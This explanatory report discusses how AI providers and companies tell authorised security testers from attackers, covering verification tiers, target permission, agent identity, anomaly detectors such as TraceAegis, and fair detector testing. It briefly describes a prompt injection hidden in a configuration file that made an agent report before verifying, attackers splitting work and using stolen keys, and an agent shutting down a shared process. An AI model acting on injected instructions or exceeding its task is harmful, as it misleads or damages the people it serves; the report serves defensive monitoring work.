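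$$\frac{P(\text{tester}\mid E)}{P(\text{attacker}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{tester})}{P(\text{attacker})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{tester})}{P(E\mid\text{attacker})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often testers and attackers produce the evidence.

Suppose 1,000 accounts ask a model for help breaking into a network, and 900 belong to testers and 100 to attackers. The odds are 9 to 1 that a given account belongs to a tester. If 80% of each group say they are conducting an authorised test, 720 testers and 80 attackers make the claim, and the odds are still 9 to 1. Accepting the claim would let 80 attackers through, while flagging every account that makes it, as Magaziner suggested, would flag 720 testers. The claim could count slightly against an account if attackers took more care to make it. If 95% of attackers and 60% of testers made it, the odds would fall to 5.7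 to 1.

Now suppose the company introduces a check that 90% of testers and 2% of attackers pass, a likelihood ratio of 45. 810 testers and two attackers pass, so the odds that an account that passes belongs to a tester rise to 405 to 1. If attackers had outnumbered testers nine to one at the start, the same check would have raised the odds only to 5 to 1.

Failing the check is much weaker evidence. In the first example, 90 testers and 98 attackers fail, so almost half of the rejected accounts belong to honest people. Those people may also have similar backgrounds. If 800 of the testers work for established firms and all pass, but only ten of the 100 independent researchers do, then every tester the company wrongly rejects is an independent researcher.

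A second check multiplies the odds again only if it catches attackers who got past the first. It doesn't help against an attacker who takes over a tester's account, because that account has already passed both checks.

### Verified access to security tools

AI companies have begun to check who is asking before they relax their safeguards. Anthropic introduced the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026.

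| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations only | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, after a review with the US government | None |

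Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs a professional accreditation or similar proof. A smaller firm without accreditation can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

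Passing these checks is good evidence that an applicant exists and does security work, but it doesn't show that any particular target has agreed to a test. A state-sponsored group could also register a company, hire certified testers and wait a year. That takes far more money and time than typing a false claim into a prompt, so the checks should stop many ordinary criminals, but their likelihood ratio will be lower for well-funded spies.

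Stolen accounts give attackers an easier way in. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys in a campaign with several victims. The verification programme initially let Defense Access users keep API keys for up to seven days, long enough for a break-in that takes hours. Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as the date when this tier would stop allowing long-lived keys.

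Verification therefore can't replace monitoring. By default, Anthropic retains data from users in the programme and has people review automated safety flags. It can also withdraw access.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also combines verification with monitoring. Automated classifiers monitor for suspicious activity. Researchers who need more permissive models can express interest in an invitation-only programme, but those who aren't invited have to use the more restricted models. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) says access should increase with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

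Independent researchers face a clearer limit at Anthropic, where individuals can apply only for Defense Access. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a vulnerability listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. An individual researcher with several such credits still can't apply for that tier. They would have to set up a company and then either earn a new credit in its name or meet the requirements for smaller firms.

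### Permission for a particular target

A signed agreement for a test names the authorised systems and dates. If the AI company had a copy, software could check the target of each scan or login against it. Splitting up the work would have helped GTG-1002 less against this check, because an agent needs a network's address to scan it. Jobs that need no address, such as sorting a downloaded database, could still have passed.

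An agreement can be forged, or the signer may not control every system it lists, as when a company approves a test of servers that belong to its hosting provider. Anthropic accepts a redacted statement of work from smaller firms, but only as one possible sign of recent business. An earlier contract doesn't show that the current target has agreed to a test, and the redaction may have removed the client's name.

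Confirmation from the target's owner is stronger because it does not come from the applicant. GTG-1002 would have needed it from about 30 organisations. Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is reasonable for a company that tests its own systems, but the applicant is still vouching for its own procedure. Firms that test clients' systems need separate approval for that service, and the listed requirements don't include a message from each client.

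Anthropic already uses a technique that could provide such confirmation. Applicants who reach Claude through a cloud provider prove that they control their cloud account by running a command or creating a special role in it. The owner of a target could approve a test in the same way. However, an intruder who had taken over an administrator's account could approve their own attack.

Independent researchers often have no client to sign anything, and a system's owner may never answer a stranger's email. A bug bounty, in which a company publicly invites people to find flaws under set rules, can take the place of a contract. Anthropic allows independent bounty research in every tier, but individuals are limited to the work that Defense Access covers. An AI company could check a researcher's target against the published bounty rules without asking for more paperwork.

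A researcher who looks for flaws in a copy of a program on their own laptop is a harder case. They don't need another owner's permission, but a request to exploit that copy may look just like a request to exploit someone else's server. Requiring a contract blocks legitimate work, while accepting the researcher's word means relying again on a claim anyone can make. The AI company could instead confine the agent to a sandbox with no access to outside systems, which would limit the harm if the claim were false.

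### Agents with an accountable operator

A website's owner usually sees an agent's network address and whatever label the sender chose, such as CHATGPTTEST1 in requests to the UN's statistics platform. A digital credential issued to a registered operator is much harder to fake than such a label. Anthropic recommends a system called Workload Identity Federation, in which a program uses short-lived credentials from its organisation's own identity system instead of a fixed key. Anthropic can then tell which organisation's program is calling Claude, but the owners of the systems the program contacts can't. For them to know, the agent would have to present a credential there too, and they would need a way to contact its operator.

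Such an identity shows who is responsible for an agent but not what the agent may do. A prompt injection can redirect an agent with valid credentials, and a thief can use a stolen credential until it expires. An operator can also register under several names. Still, if GTG-1002 had needed a verified operator for every account, Anthropic could have added up each operator's scans and logins across accounts instead of judging each account separately.

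For independent researchers, the main drawback is losing anonymity, which some want because companies have threatened people who reported flaws. A trusted intermediary could reduce this problem by keeping the researcher's name private and passing on messages. On Moltbook, such an intermediary would have let the moderators ask Zenity's researchers about their links before deciding whether to remove the posts.

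## Detectors for company agents, and how to test them

A company that runs its own agents can look up what it told them to do, which Moltbook's moderators and the managers of a public website could not. Even so, 46% of security professionals said they were not at all effective at establishing normal behaviour for agents, in a survey published in November 2026 by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software. IT Brew reports that the survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and that 43.6% had difficulty defining a baseline for agents' normal behaviour.

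Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* adds that about two in five respondents called their organisations very or extremely effective. Only about half reported keeping baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for people's sign-ins. The share without an agent baseline is close to the share that chose "not at all effective", so the survey may mostly show that many companies haven't tried yet. About 72% thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour in software accounts than in people, which is hard to reconcile with fewer having baselines for those accounts.

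Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies struggle because they lack an inventory of their agents and don't know who is responsible for each one. Short-lived agents make this worse. One security chief in the survey described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may see network traffic from such an agent but be unable to tell which agent sent it, and an agent created for a single job has no past behaviour to compare with its current activity.

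Information about permission is often missing too. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* summarises a survey by the security vendor Cequence and the research firm EMA, in which only 34% of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted an action. Most relied on periodic reviews or on permissions from the agent's first day.

### Learning a workflow from its traces

When an agent repeats one kind of task, software can learn the usual steps from the traces it leaves. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that does this using only the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses, without the agent's prompts or written reasoning.

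One of the TraceAegis test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It calls one tool for a list of symptom keywords, another for recommended departments, and then one or more of 18 department tools for instructions. TraceAegis assigns each tool a level according to where it appears in past traces. The keyword tool is on level one, the recommendation tool on level two and the department tools on level three. The department tools share a level because a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may get the instructions for orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

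TraceAegis then splits each trace into units. This patient's trace becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. A language model writes a rule for each kind of unit, for example that knee pain or arm pain may lead to orthopaedics. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its units have occurred before and whether the conditions in their rules hold. It flags a trace that calls a department before looking up the symptoms. It also flags one that follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

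Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces from the triage agent, and the same numbers from an agent that handles purchasing requests. Half of the abnormal traces followed unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper requests or malicious tool responses. The other half followed familiar sequences but had the wrong content. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal triage traces, while the same model without TraceAegis found 233. For purchasing, the figures were 280 and 227. All 20 purchasing anomalies that TraceAegis missed followed familiar sequences.

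The published scores imply that the triage test also contained 300 benign traces, of which TraceAegis wrongly flagged ten. Its precision was about 97% on this test, where half the traces were abnormal. Attacks are much rarer on the imaginary platform from the background section, at 100 among 1,000,000 daily sessions. The same error rates there would produce about 33,000 false alarms and 96 true ones, a precision of 0.3%.

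The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences created by the company's attack team. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. No single step looked malicious, so the order of steps was useful evidence. But all 140 cases came from two types of manipulation, and the researchers give no false-positive rate for this test.

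TraceAegis is least suited to agents that experiment. It defines any sequence that departs from past ones as abnormal. The benign test traces came from valid requests that received the expected responses, so the false-positive rate is little guide to how often the detector would flag harmless new behaviour. Improvisation during the learning period would also weaken the detector. Under the published algorithm, if an agent returns to its first tool even once in that period, every tool it used in between moves to the first level, and the detector then ignores the order of those tools.

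Even a correct flag may not indicate an attack. Liu and colleagues count as anomalies both a triage tool that mistakenly recommends psychiatry for back pain and a tool that tries to take control of the agent. The hospital would want to know about both, but only the second is a matter for the security team.

### Google's inventory example

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which customers can request to try, does not require an agent to follow a fixed workflow. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical methods and small machine-learning models first scan all traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. If necessary, a further check examines individual tool calls.

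Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example of this process. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time starting further down the catalogue, until it has retrieved everything in it. The agent causes no errors and breaks no explicit policy. The statistical pass flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The language model then processes the whole exchange, classifies it as systematic scraping and reports resource exhaustion, with "Critical" severity and a probability of 95%. Its suggestions include limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

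The description of the pattern is surely right, but the verdict depends on facts that aren't in the calls. A warehouse manager doing a stocktake needs the whole catalogue, as does an engineer moving it to a new database or an auditor checking it against the accounts. If the tool returns at most 100 items per call, the only way to get the whole catalogue is page by page, and using the largest page size means fewer calls. The same calls would be improper if the user was a customer entitled only to look up single products, or if the company had told staff to use a nightly export because bulk requests slow the system.

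To decide, a reviewer would need to know the user's role, the reason for the request, the rules for bulk access and the load on the server. The reviewer could establish resource exhaustion only from the load. A catalogue of 20,000 items takes 200 calls, which might overload one server but not another.

Google Cloud's reference documentation defines the confidence score, 95% in this case, as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. An annual stocktake is a true anomaly, so the score could be accurate even though the user did nothing wrong. But a company can set its applications to block an agent's later calls when severity and probability exceed chosen thresholds, which could stop the stocktake halfway through.

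The review happens outside the live process, so it doesn't slow the agent, but it also can't stop the calls that prompted it. The language model also can't correct what the statistical pass misses. The fraud in the background section's table, with one login and one change to a supplier's bank details, might never reach the model.

Google is working on letting customers describe in ordinary language what counts as an anomaly in their business, combine these descriptions with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. A company could then state that its warehouse managers may download the catalogue, but it would still have to know its policy well enough to write it down.

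### What Snowflake's test shows about context

Snowflake, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data, has tested a detector that takes permission into account. A small model screens each agent's trace, and a more capable one examines the suspicious traces together with information such as the user's role and the scope of any authorised test.

Over three weeks, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test security by attacking systems. It initially found potentially risky activity by all of these users, but raised no alerts once it took into account what their tests allowed. Because the sessions were the same before and after, this is good evidence that context can remove false alarms. But a detector that ignored everyone on the testing team would also have raised no alerts, so the result doesn't yet show that context improves accuracy overall.

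To rule that out, Snowflake would have needed sessions in which a tester went beyond the agreed targets, but it reports no such sessions. OpenAI's handling of the port-sweep alert on 27 June showed that the distinction matters in practice. A model that learns that a user is an authorised tester could likewise overlook a scan that the test doesn't allow.

In a separate trial on about 12,000 traces from engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One had an agent that had shut down a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were doing ordinary software development that resembled a search for computers on a network. One correct flag out of three is respectable when real problems are so rare, but three flags are too few to estimate precision.

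The number of missed cases is uncertain. Three language models independently reviewed every trace, including those that the detector had judged harmless, and people examined only the traces on which the models disagreed. If all three models overlooked the same attack, it would have counted as harmless. Snowflake could have estimated this error by having people also check some traces on which the models agreed.

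Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 traces a day and says it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. It doesn't say how many of those flags are justified.

### When a second stage helps

Both companies use a cheap first stage and a more careful second one. On the imaginary platform, the detector from the background section raised 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones a day. Suppose a second stage keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. The precision becomes

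$$\frac{0.9\times 99}{0.9\times 99+0.01\times 9{,}999}=\frac{89.1}{189.1}\approx 47\%$$

The company loses about ten real attacks a day but has 189 alarms to investigate instead of 10,098.

The calculation holds only if the second stage clears 99% of the harmless sessions that the first stage flagged. That is much harder than clearing 99% of all harmless sessions, most of which are routine. The harmless sessions that reach the second stage are the stocktakes, security tests and new assignments that looked suspicious to the first. If the second stage wrongly flags them for the same reasons, most of the benefit disappears.

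| Share of the 9,999 false alarms that the second stage keeps | False alarms left per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If the second stage kept every false alarm, precision would be slightly lower than with no second stage, because the company would lose a tenth of the true alarms.

A larger model can correct some errors by reading the trace more carefully, but it can't find a permission that the trace doesn't record. To find one, the second stage needs information that the first lacked, such as the assignment or the target owner's consent. Snowflake also plans to use signals from Private Safety Processing, an automated review that OpenAI can run without keeping customers' content. These signals would add most where OpenAI has information that isn't in Snowflake's records, and less where they only provide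 another opinion on the same trace.

A company can measure the overlap by giving the second stage a sample of the first stage's false alarms. An error rate measured on randomly chosen harmless sessions would be far too optimistic.

### The cost of records and reviewers

Reviewing a session requires a record of it. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractically expensive. Even if the bank paid, the data would be scattered among companies that don't share them.

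Automated review now takes less compute. Anthropic's classifiers for harmful outputs once added 23% to the compute needed to run a model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by checking all traffic with a lightweight method and running the heavier analysis only on what it flagged. The saving depends on the first check being selective, because the heavier analysis would run constantly if harmless new behaviour kept triggering it.

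People's time is harder to save. If each alarm on the imaginary platform takes 15 minutes to investigate, the 10,098 alarms from the single detector would occupy 316 analysts working eight hours a day. The 189 alarms left after a successful second stage would occupy six. But just over half of the respondents in Abnormal AI's survey said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. At four hours each, the 189 alarms would occupy about 95 analysts. Analysts can surely dismiss many false alarms faster than that, but only if they can find out what the agent's task was.

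Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less and concentrating on agents that can do serious harm. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. This is sensible as long as the company considers what the agent can access as well as what it does. A meeting agent with access to everyone's mailbox needs closer monitoring.

They also mention that network monitoring became practical partly through sampling, such as recording one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for measuring traffic, but it works poorly for finding rare attacks. If the imaginary platform kept one session in 1,000, it would record one of its 100 daily attacks about every ten days. A short record of every session, listing the tools, targets and permissions involved, would be more useful than a complete record of a few sessions.

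Some of the data are also sensitive. Google's detector requires companies to log what people ask their agents and what the agents reply. The vendor Trellix surveyed 600 heads of security, most of whom count AI agents as insiders. The barrier to detecting insider incidents that they named most often, at 46%, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), respondents said that detecting such an incident took about seven hours and responding another eight. The GTG-1002 attackers could extract and sort a victim's database in less time than that.

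### A test with behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis built their test of unapproved agents around pairs that look alike, and a test for telling experiments from attacks would need such pairs too. They wrote 12 small agents and ran them on one Windows laptop. A typical agent contacted a language-model service every five seconds and sent a harmless command to the command shell each time. The agents made real connections, but the services refused every request because the keys were invalid.

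Three of the nine harmless programs were behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted a software library or a Microsoft service instead. Five others did ordinary developer work, such as downloading and installing packages. The ninth was a script running with a setting that often indicates the use of a language model.

The researchers compared their program, Agent Detector, with three simpler detectors. Each program ran under observation for 24 seconds, and the researchers repeated the whole test five times. A detection counts in the table if it occurred in most runs.

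| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | File names of known AI tools | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | A script-running program with a secure web connection and a command shell | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any program with such a connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | Connections to known AI services, combined with behaviour, settings and installed software | 12 | 0 |

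Both behavioural rules flagged the three twins and a package installation, which are four of the nine harmless programs, so each had a false-positive rate of 44%. The signature detector found nothing because the agents were home-made scripts. Agent Detector made no errors by this count, but with only nine harmless programs, the result is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 34%.

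The conditions also favoured Agent Detector. It scanned each agent three times within seconds of its start, while in a company it would scan once an hour. When Canale and Soulis scanned an agent with intermittent connections at 40 random moments, Agent Detector found it only 15 times. For some services, it could identify a connection only while the computer still had the service's name stored, which was never longer than five minutes. In an extra test not included in the table, an agent reached its model through an intermediary that wasn't in Agent Detector's catalogue. Both behavioural rules flagged the agent but Agent Detector missed it, so information about identity works only if someone keeps it up to date.

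Five of the 21 programs in the table were not a fair test of the final version, because the researchers had already used them to correct earlier versions. An early version wrongly flagged the script with the suspicious setting, and the next version missed four agents. The researchers fixed both problems and ran the same programs again. They say these five cases show only that the fixes worked.

Another error arose because an AI coding agent was running the test. One test program started a tool server, a small program that gives agents access to files. Agent Detector traces such a server back through the programs that launched it and assigns it to the nearest one connected to a language model. In the first run, this was the coding agent. That was correct for the laptop, since the coding agent had started the whole chain, but the researchers were testing whether Agent Detector could recognise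 the test program, so the detection was credited to the wrong agent. They fixed this by starting each test program through a launcher that exited immediately, which cut the link to the coding agent.

The same confusion could arise in any company that uses agents to test its monitoring. If one agent launches all the simulated attacks, a detector may learn to recognise that agent and then miss a real attacker. The test record therefore has to show which actions came from the test equipment.

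### What a fair test needs

To test whether a detector can tell an experiment from an attack, a company can adapt the idea of behavioural twins, using pairs of cases that differ only in permission. It could record an agent scanning a server and attach two sets of documents to the trace, one in which the server's owner has approved the scan for that day and one in which the approval covers a different server. A detector that reads only the trace will give both versions the same label, so it will always get one wrong.

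The pairs should also vary who is acting. If testers always have permission in the test data and other employees never do, a detector can score perfectly by looking at job titles. The company should therefore include cases where testers exceed their scope and cases where other employees have permission for something unusual. It should also withhold from the detector any document that didn't exist when the agent acted, since a live monitor could not have read it.

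Pairs show whether a detector can make the distinction, but half of their cases are attacks, so the company has to recalculate precision for the base rate it expects. That requires a good estimate of the false-positive rate, which a small test can't provide. If a detector raises no false alarm in *n* independent harmless sessions, the 95% upper limit for the false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. A test with 300 harmless sessions can therefore rule out rates above 1%. The imaginary platform needs a rate no higher than 0.01% for about half of its alarms to be real, and ruling out higher rates takes about 30,000 sessions without a false alarm.

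Those sessions should come from ordinary work, including days when people give their agents new tasks. They also have to be reasonably independent, because thirty thousand nightly runs of one invoice agent mostly repeat the same evidence.

To measure the share of attacks a detector catches, the company can add simulated attacks, with the consent of everyone whose systems they touch, and count how many the detector finds. The result applies only to attacks like the simulated ones, so people who haven't seen the detector's rules should design the simulations. The company can't measure this share from ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how many attacks that traffic contains. Checking unflagged sessions at random would reveal little, because if one session in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.1 attacks even if the detector had missed them all.

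Because normal behaviour drifts, the test sessions should come from a later period than those used to build the detector. If the company splits one month's sessions at random, the detector will have learned from sessions that took place minutes before or after the test sessions. The company could, for example, fix the detector's rules and thresholds at the end of March, then measure its errors in April and again in June. The test period should include at least one change of language model or instructions. If the company adjusts the detector after seeing the June results, it needs July's sessions for the next test.

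The company should also keep some agents entirely out of the detector's training data. Otherwise the detector may just memorise that one agent often opens thousands of files. Methods such as TraceAegis need many traces of a workflow before they can judge the next one, so the useful test is to measure how their error rates change after ten, 100 and 1,000 traces from a new agent. An agent that exists for 30 seconds may never provide more than one trace, so a detector meant to cover such agents has to work from the assignment and its authorised scope on the first run.
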